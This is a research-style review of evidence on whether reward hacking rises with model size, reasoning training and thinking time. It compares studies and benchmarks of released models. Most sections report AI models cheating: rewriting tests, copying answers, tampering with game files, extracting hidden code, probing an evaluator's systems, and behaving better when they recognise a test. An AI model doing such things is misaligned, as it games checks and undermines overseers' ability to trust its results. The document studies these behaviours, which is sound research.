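About 25 of the 62 entries involve some form of artificial evolution, and only one involves a language model. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a later unofficial copy with 69 entries, has seven about language models. These counts show that a system needs very little capability to surprise people. They don't measure how often systems behave surprisingly, so they aren't evidence that simple evolved programs do it far more than today's most capable systems.

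In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed, and some grew very tall and gained speed by falling over. In 2013, Westley Weimer described GenProg, a program that repaired software by evolution. Its task was to fix a sorting program, and the test checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program output an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted.

Neither system understood running or sorting. Evolution keeps whatever scores well, so it can reach a loophole without anything in the system representing what a loophole is. Surprising strategies therefore do not require high capability. They might still become more common or more inventive as capability increases, but testing this requires comparing stronger systems with weaker ones instead of assuming that weak systems never produce surprising strategies.

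A simple evolutionary algorithm that tests a million variants may find an exploit that a more capable system misses in ten attempts. To compare systems fairly, researchers therefore need to record how many attempts each one made, including those within a single run.

### What a record needs to become data

A case can be used as data when its record lets someone else calculate a rate and check the judgement behind it. The table lists the five fields this requires and compares the CoastRunners entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* with METR's results for Optimize LLM Foundry, the task on which o3 cheated in every run.

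| Field | What to record | CoastRunners entry | METR's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The intended goal, the exact scoring rule and any instructions | Finish the race; no scoring rule | Task named, with the wording of four added instructions |
| System | The version, its tools and what it could access | "Reinforcement learning agent" | An early version of o3 |
| Number of runs | Every run, including those in which nothing unusual happened | None | 21 |
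| Expected routes | The strategies that designers foresaw, written down before the first run | Only the intended route | No list |
| Who judged | The people or software that classified each run, and their rule | Krakovna, for the list as a whole | METR's staff, who read every run |

Researchers can often recover the first three fields from old logs, and new judges can reclassify the runs. The expected routes are much harder to recover, because designers who have watched the boat circle can no longer say reliably whether they would have thought of that route.

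## Experiments that change a system's training or size

Collected cases come from systems that differ in almost everything, including their tasks. An experiment can keep the tasks fixed and change one property of the system. Choosing that property is difficult because "capability" covers at least three. Developers can make a model larger by giving it more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They can add reasoning training, which rewards a language model for reaching checkable answers after writing out its reasoning. Or they can let an unchanged model reason for longer before it answers. A new model often differs from its predecessor in all three, so comparing their exploit rates doesn't show which property caused a difference.

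### Early experiments with wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on deliberately wrong rewards in simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Each of the nine wrong rewards had a matching true reward, which the researchers used only to evaluate the agents. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

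In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was short journeys, but the reward was based on average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the cars on the ramp stayed still.

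This change came abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions and found them with four of the nine wrong rewards. The true reward fell with five of the nine. A designer who had tested only small networks on the highway would have seen cars merging normally, which is the situation described in Arbital's warning about context disasters. The new behaviour was also hard to detect automatically. Pan and colleagues tried three detectors that compared an agent's choices with those of a trusted small network, and two of them scored 53% and 55% on this task, compared with 50% for guessing.

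The count of five depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward was based on the cost of treatment for a patient who can't afford the safest plan. A doctor might prefer what the larger network did. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and scored higher, so the wrong reward did no harm, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

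Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When agents on a traffic task could control their cars more precisely, the reward they trained on stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Better information about infections slightly lowered the true reward in the COVID task. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that undervalued smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had caused no such fall with what appears to be the same reward. So even in one game, the effect of greater capability on the true reward can depend on which kind of capability the researchers increase.

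Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran a related test on language models. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Human judges were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers to score well on the smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored those answers.

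One method of optimisation was best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moved the answers from the original model's by *d*, the square root of a standard measure of difference between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The large model's score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

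where α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they were harder to exploit.

The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same *d*. The gap between the small reward model's score and the large one's was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to over-optimise faster. They warn that they tried only two sizes, and that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a reward model actively.

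These two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the highway task, the small network that Pan and colleagues trusted had a single hidden layer of four units, so it may have been unable to represent the better-scoring strategy. By contrast, both of Gao and colleagues' models could already write a long or flattering answer. Size may still affect which weakness a model exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers training methods that don't use a reward model, found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length.

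### Reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, whose empty-file and customer-service tests appeared earlier, built eight settings in all.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer for the empty file |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival Slack assistant |
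| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming, easy | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Programming, hard | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer after being told that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

They ran these on four pairs of models, where developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first further. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. The second model had the higher exploit rate in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Without that pair, the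 smallest rise was 56%, for DeepSeek. (*Reward Hacking Benchmark* points the same way in its comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero.)

The exploit rate rose in seven of the eight settings. The average relative rise was 43% in the five non-coding settings and 301% in the three coding settings (data entry and the two programming ones). A 301% rise means the rate roughly quadrupled, but relative rises look large when the starting rate is low, because a rise from 2% to 8% counts the same as one from 20% to 80%.

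Part of the rise in coding may come from ability, since in settings such as data entry, the models without reasoning training had more trouble getting far enough to use the exploit. The exploits were easy by design, such as choosing a wrong answer after reading that it will score highly, so the study measures willingness to use an exploit much more than the ability to invent one.

Two changes to the prompts support this reading. In the data-entry setting, when the researchers told models to skip any impossible task, the exploit rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. In the sales setting, rates dropped to nearly zero when the researchers told models not to use the specific exploit. The models' abilities hadn't changed, so the prompts must have changed their willingness to use the exploits.

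The pairs also don't fully isolate reasoning training. The second model in each of the four pairs learned from mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, but some also trained with reward models on a wider range of tasks, and OLMo had a further stage of learning from preferences. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether the models learned specific exploits during training or whether reasoning itself makes exploits more likely.

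In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had more control because they trained the models themselves. The models had to use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers and reach a target. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing its numbers or target, or rewriting the test to accept any answer. The researchers could check the arithmetic to see whether a model had actually solved the puzzle.

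Only two of eight small models learned to cheat during this training, while the other six got better at the puzzle. Reasoning training with an open loophole was not enough to make most of them exploit it, perhaps because an honest solution received just as much reward.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a training stage before reinforcement learning, in which models learned from about 15,600 worked answers by OpenAI's o4-mini. All the answers had passed the test, but about 190 of them (1.2%) had done so by cheating. The models almost never cheated after this stage alone. But after the same reinforcement learning as before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its final test runs, though it had not learned to cheat without the examples. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process, its cheating stayed near zero, which shows that reinforcement learning had amplified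 a habit the model picked up from those few examples.

If something similar happened to the four pairs, their higher exploit rates may reflect flaws in particular training data as much as reasoning training in general. Earlier training can also distort experiments that start from recent models. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses two models from late 2024 because many later ones had already been through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

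Exploit rates also depend on the length of training. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer, in some versions as a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to use the calculations, but it eventually earned close to the full reward in every version. Two models could therefore have different exploit rates halfway through training and the same rate at the end. *SimHack* (2026) addresses this by recording the onset of reward hacking, which it defines as the first training step at which at least half of sampled attempts exploit the reward.

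### Thinking time

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long released models could reason. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens (short pieces of text) and high effort meant 16,000. For OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro, they used the developers' low and high settings.

All six models had a higher average exploit rate at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, all six rates would rise by chance in about one in 64 experiments. So higher effort probably does raise the exploit rate, but only weakly. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models.

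Individual settings differed from the average, and every model had at least one in which more effort lowered its exploit rate. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models also had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. Extra reasoning can help a model work out an exploit, but it also gives the model a chance to reconsider one. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model and the task.

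### Larger models under the same reward

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text. Each model saw images paired with questions, and had to answer the harmless questions and refuse the risky ones. The simplest reward checked only whether the model had refused. A better one also compared the response with a reference answer. A much larger model from the same family then judged which responses were reward hacking.

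| Share of responses judged to be hacking | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward checks only for refusal | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Reward also uses a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards but didn't stop. With the simpler reward, most of the improvement had occurred by 8 billion parameters. The test had 320 questions, so the difference between the two largest models is only about three responses. Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of responses were rated worse in a second comparison than those the model gave before reinforcement learning.

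The main exploit was to refuse harmless questions, and the reward itself helps explain why small models relied on it. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it cost 3. Answering a harmless question earned 1.5 points and refusing it cost 1.5. Other parts of the reward mildly favoured short responses. If a model thinks a question is risky with probability *p*, refusing pays better on average when

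3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) > −3*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above one third. About 36% of the training questions were risky. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would therefore do best by refusing everything, for an average of about 0.12 points, while one that could always tell them apart would earn about 2.04. Greater ability makes this exploit less worthwhile, as in the earlier argument that strong systems sometimes no longer need to exploit.

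Yao and colleagues also tried a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the question, so a model could not earn the maximum by doing the task properly. For models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with one training algorithm and between 67% and 68% with another. With a third, it fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as model size increased. Larger size therefore reduced hacking less reliably under this reward.

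This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. In their sales, programming and multiple-choice settings, a model can't get the top score without the exploit, so better honest work won't lower the exploit rate. The puzzle in *Countdown-Code* gives full reward for honest work. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat on it without being shown any examples of cheating, by changing the target to a number it could reach. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat under the same conditions.

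In the multimodal study, the judge counted generic or irrelevant answers as hacking, so some of the small models' ordinary mistakes may have raised their rates. Yao and colleagues also tested only one family of models, and they stored the 2-billion version's parameters less precisely during the first stage of training. Khalifa and colleagues show that the effect of size can also depend on the training data. Llama3.2-3B cheated in less than 20% of runs after learning from the 1.2% of bad examples, but in about 80% after training on a smaller set with 5% to 20% bad examples.

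### Exploits that were missing from the training data

None of the results so far show whether a model can find a kind of exploit it hasn't learned. EleutherAI, a research group, came closer to answering this in *Investigating reward hacking*. It built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, trained models on examples of 13 types, then tested them on the other 13.

Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of the new exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The two models were about equally able to find the exploits but differed greatly in how readily they used them. Researchers who tested only without the instruction could have mistaken Qwen's low rate for a lack of ability.

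The 35% is still weak evidence of invention. EleutherAI had planted every exploit, and the problem descriptions contained hints that made the exploits possible to work out. The training mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were a few exceptions. For example, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B managed to replace part of the program's functionality with a fake only after training.

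EleutherAI tested two sizes from each model family, but only GPT-OSS 20B and 120B give a usable comparison within a family. Qwen 3 4B was too weak to study because it missed many types of exploit, and its honest attempts often contained errors that inadequate tests failed to catch, so those attempts passed and looked like exploits. GPT-OSS 20B used more exploits than the larger Qwen 3 32B when nobody asked for them, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of size because the two models were also trained differently.

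Khalifa and colleagues found a different kind of transfer, in which cheating carried over to new tasks but the method changed. During training on the number puzzle, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had seen bad examples almost always cheated by rewriting the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. The researchers then gave it ordinary programming problems from a standard benchmark. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. The usual exploit on these problems was to copy the expected answers into the program, a method programmers have long known.

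### Which causes the experiments isolate

| Change | Experiment | Effect on exploits | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Pan and colleagues | True reward fell with five of nine wrong rewards | Choice of true reward; tiny networks |
| Size | Gao and colleagues | Almost none | Only two sizes |
| Size | Yao and colleagues | Fewer in larger models | Weak models' mistakes; one family |
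| Reasoning training | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | More in all four pairs | Other training; access to the exploit |
| Reasoning training | Khalifa and colleagues | Two of eight models learned to cheat | Earlier training of each model |
| Thinking time | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Slightly more on average | Mixed results across settings |

Thinking time is the best isolated of the three, because the same model takes the same tests with only its reasoning effort changed. It has a small and inconsistent effect on the exploit rate. Several experiments come close to isolating size, but their results conflict on whether larger systems exploit more or less. Greater size seems to increase exploitation when it lets a system reach a better-scoring exploit, and to reduce it when it lets the system earn the reward honestly.

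Reasoning training has the most consistent effect in large models, but those models were also changed in other ways at the same time. In small models, where researchers controlled the training, the effect depended heavily on what the models had learned beforehand. None of these experiments varies both size and reasoning training on the same tasks, so they can't show whether reasoning training has a stronger effect on larger models.

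They also provide much more evidence about the exploit rate than about invention. The highway agents are the clearest case of a new kind of strategy appearing as a system grows, but Pan and colleagues did not record whether anyone had predicted it. Most of the language-model experiments count only exploits that the researchers had already identified.

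## Comparisons of exploit rates across released models

Tests of released models cover many more systems than the training experiments, including some of the strongest. The drawback is that released models differ in several ways at once, including whatever each developer did to discourage cheating. If greater capability strongly raised exploit rates, a comparison of enough models should still show the pattern, but most of these studies don't.

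### Studies that found no rise

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each task asked a model to find a hidden string of letters and numbers by hacking a simulated computer system, within a stated scope. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside that scope or did something the rules prohibited, even if the attempt failed. A language model read the full record of each run and flagged any cheating. AISI tested this monitor on cases that people had already identified, but the monitor may still have missed some cheating, so the rates are lower bounds.

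The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs per model, each rate has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank, as are the two Claude models. The difference between the developers is clearer, with a combined rate of about 12.7% for OpenAI's models and 8.4% for Anthropic's.

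AISI concludes that cheating shows no clear trend with capability and depends heavily on how developers train a model. However, it doesn't publish capability scores alongside the cheating rates, and a comparison of five models from two developers could detect only a strong trend.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared ten models on 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each model worked in a folder that held the test script and most of the test cases, so it could solve the problem, copy the expected answers into its program or change the tests. The researchers counted copied answers and most changes to the tests as reward hacking. GPT-5 judged the programs, software looked for edited test files, and people reviewed cases flagged by either. The capability measure was the share of problems a model solved.

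Hacking showed no significant trend with release date across the ten models. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, it fell over time and as the share of solved problems rose. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an unusually high rate on the well-posed problems. On a few other problems, where the tests rejected valid answers, o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

A third study, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), seems to show that capability reduces gaming. It gave agents 30 large programming projects, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. For a database, visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test runs a query that does both. The study's "reward hacking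 gap", the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

This gap could reflect gaming, programming mistakes or both. One reason to suspect gaming is that the written specification already required the features to work together, so a program that met it would pass both sets of tests. But an honest programmer who built every feature and failed to connect them would also have a gap. Every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score, and the result may largely mean that stronger models write better software. Some of the gap was deliberate, since one agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. The size of the gap doesn't show how much of it came from cases like that.

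### Similar ability, different exploit rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the source of the 0% to 13.9% range of exploit rates cited earlier, tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Its author planted no loopholes but left grading scripts and stray metadata where the models could reach them, as many public tests do. Software then checked each run's log against fixed rules for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the scoring and forging intermediate results.

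The benchmark also reports how often each model completed its tasks, which allows a direct comparison with capability.

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

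Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate, yet o3 used exploits in about one run in eight and Opus 4.5 used none. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. OpenAI's more successful models mostly had higher exploit rates, but among Anthropic's models the rate rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet and then dropped to zero.

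Task success is an imperfect measure of capability here because a run could count as both a success and an exploit. In one log-searching task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied it in two steps, instead of the roughly eight needed to solve the task honestly. The answers were right, so the run counted as a success. The smallest differences in exploit rates also deserve little weight. The paper describes ten instances of six steps for each family of tasks, so a single exploit should add 1.7 percentage points, yet it reports rates as low as 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3. Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with the stated sample, but the discrepancy casts little doubt on a gap as large as the one between V3 and R1-Zero.

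*Hack-Verifiable Environments* measures ability by a hack-free win rate, the share of games a model won among those in which it used no planted loophole. Its hack rate is the share of three-game sequences in which the model used at least one planted loophole. Averaged over the four types of loophole, hack rates for 12 models ran from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between hack rate and hack-free win rate is 0.33, or 0.08 without the weakest player, Gemma 4 31B. The two measures aren't fully separate, because if a model cheats mainly in games it is losing, excluding those games raises its hack-free win rate.

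### Results that point the other way

The strongest counterexample is the June result for GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned earlier. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same agent software. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

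METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. METR explains that the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
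| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, it believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. In this case, a strong model cheated at a high rate, but the cheating also made it difficult to measure how strong the model was. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

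In a 2025 study, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research told agents to win at chess against Stockfish and gave them access to the files that ran the game. No language model at the time could beat Stockfish honestly. A language model judged whether each agent had tried to manipulate the game instead of playing it. In the standard version of the test, o1-preview did so in 36% of runs and OpenAI's later model o3 did so in 88%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

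*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) also reports that, in fully simulated tests with its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In October, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed "motivated reasoning" more often than less capable models from the same company, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it carry on with its approach. This result measures how a model justifies a prohibited action rather than how often it takes one.

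The table sets out the seven main studies.

| Study | Tasks | What counts | Detector | Capability measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking puzzles with a stated scope | An out-of-scope or prohibited action | Language-model monitor | No score published | 7.8% to 14.1%, no clear trend |
| Gabor and colleagues | 154 contest problems | Copied answers or altered tests | GPT-5, edit detection and human review | Share of problems solved | No trend over time; a fall among Anthropic's reasoning models |
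| Zhao and colleagues | 30 software projects | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Hidden tests | MMLU | Smaller gap in stronger models |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Multi-step jobs with software tools | Any of six kinds of exploit | Fixed rules applied to logs | Task success | 0% to 13.9%, weak link |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 21 text games | Use of a planted loophole | Software | Hack-free win rate | 8.5% to 28.5%, weak link |
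| METR, June 2026 | Software tasks | Exploited bugs or disallowed strategies | METR's own detection | Time horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol highest of the public models tested |
| Palisade Research, 2025 | Chess against Stockfish | An attempt to manipulate the game | Language-model judge | None | o1-preview 36%, o3 88% |

The rates in the last column can't be compared directly because they depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The security company Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.1% for the same model over 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rate of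 about 30% on a third benchmark, which is still in progress.

The ranking of models can also differ between studies. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which cheated 39% of the time. In Gray Swan's study, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *EvalSafetyGap* finds that organisations also use different judges and allow different numbers of attempts, so two of these studies can disagree without either being wrong.

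### Exploits move to harder tasks

Task difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has a standard and a hard version of each step. The hard version adds data, decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but the available exploits stay the same. A successful honest solution typically took 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard version. The rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.9% to 4.1% for GPT-4o, and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3.

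The increase for Opus 4.5 is too small to be convincing alone, but an increase in 13 models is unlikely to be chance. The relative difference between models also depends on the task version. On standard tasks, o3's exploit rate is 13 times GPT-4o's, but on hard ones it is less than five times as high.

In a related pattern, exploit rates jumped when the benchmark's chains of tasks reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer confirm that its work is right. Uncertainty about success, as well as the amount of work, may therefore encourage exploits.

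*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied difficulty more finely. It made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and the 15-puzzle by shuffling the tiles more. Each of five models played every game at five levels of difficulty, ten times per level. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps on longer projects. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and longer projects presumably make honest failure more likely too.

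A falling exploit rate on a fixed benchmark is hard to interpret because better models have fewer occasions to cheat on it, as the earlier rise-and-fall model predicted. Gabor and colleagues can't rule out that reward hacking among Anthropic's models has moved to harder tasks rather than decreased.

The studies with the largest increases in exploit rates used tasks at or beyond the limit of what models could do. Palisade's agents had no honest way to win. METR's cheating runs were so concentrated in difficult tasks that discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks. In AISI's most persistent case of cheating, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

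Exploit rates may depend on how a benchmark defines an impossible problem. On the nine problems where the tests rejected valid answers, Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 copied answers in four and Claude Sonnet 4 in three. *ImpossibleBench*, which changes test cases so that no legitimate solution can pass, had found rates of about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Sonnet 4 on similar problems. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to copy an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong, though nine problems are too few to settle this.

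Task difficulty can't be the whole explanation. On the hard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, o3 still used exploits 16 times as often as Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models were equally successful on the benchmark overall.

### Training and the choice of developer

The best evidence that training matters is the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both started from the same base model and initial training data. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, R1-Zero completed only slightly more tasks than V3 (81.2% against 77.8%), but its exploit rate was 13.9% against V3's 0.6%. The difference appeared in all four families of tasks. A 3.4-point gain in task completion is a poor explanation for a 23-fold difference in exploit rate. However, all of the later training differed, so this pair has the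 same weakness as the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared.

On the benchmark, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates than other models from the same developer. This result depends on how the models were classified. For Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as the reasoning model, while the newer, more successful Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts as an example of broader safety and helpfulness training. If the two are ordered by release date instead, Anthropic's exploit rate fell as its models improved.

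Developers' training against cheating could cause that fall even if greater capability tended to increase cheating. Gray Swan's rankings are consistent with this. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, while Grok 4.7 cheated at a rate of 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. All these companies build advanced models, so different training priorities seem likelier than a large difference in capability to explain rates as far apart as 0.8% and 62.8%. However, the rankings don't show what each company did.

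Release date is a bad substitute for capability because a newer model is usually more capable, but its developer has also had longer to find the exploits of earlier models and train against them. Exploit rates could stay flat over time even if greater capability raises them a lot, because this training could lower them by as much.

### Changing a few words in the prompt

*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) described a losing game of tic-tac-toe and the files that ran it to three models, then asked each model what it would do next. The models had no real files to change, so the study measured stated intentions. It counted any proposal to edit the board, the rules or the opponent's program as gaming.

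| Instruction to the model | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Do anything to succeed | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Play as an "evil" agent | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| Never consider a losing move | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over all six prompts, o3-mini proposed gaming in 37.1% of cases and o1 in 17.5%. Malmqvist takes this as a sign that newer reasoning models may be more inclined to exploit weaknesses. But the averages depend on which prompts he chose. With only the first two prompts, o3-mini's rate would be 3% and the other two models' rates would be 0%. The largest figures are also hard to classify because a model could reasonably interpret the word "creative" as permission to bend the rules.

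Agents in real games were less sensitive to pressure. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference to how often it cheated, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated slightly less when the stakes were higher. But hack rates fell for all five models when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and fell further, though not to zero, when it forbade hacking.

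A prompt can also reveal that the model is being tested. In a test designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes these findings, which come from a single test, as very tentative. If the effect is general, comparisons between models will become less reliable, because a newer model could score better by recognising the test without behaving any better elsewhere.

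None of the main comparisons tested all of its models with several neutral wordings of the instructions. METR acknowledges that the agent software's prompts and the exact task instructions can affect the cheating rates it observes. Wording could explain some of the difference between METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI's, which put the model close to its two predecessors.

### What the detectors miss

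The definition of reward hacking can change a measured rate more than a new model does. In a study by Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 judged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs to be reward hacking in the strict sense. Including "heuristic solutions", which handle many of the test cases but don't solve the general problem, raised the figure to 25.3%. Anthropic's own monitor flagged 14% of the same model's runs on a different set of coding tasks. Sonnet 4 could therefore seem better or worse than almost any rival, depending on whether heuristic solutions count.

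Checking only successful runs for cheating would also lower the count of exploits. In some attempts, Sonnet 4 copied answers for only a few test cases and still failed the visible tests, so such a check would have missed them.

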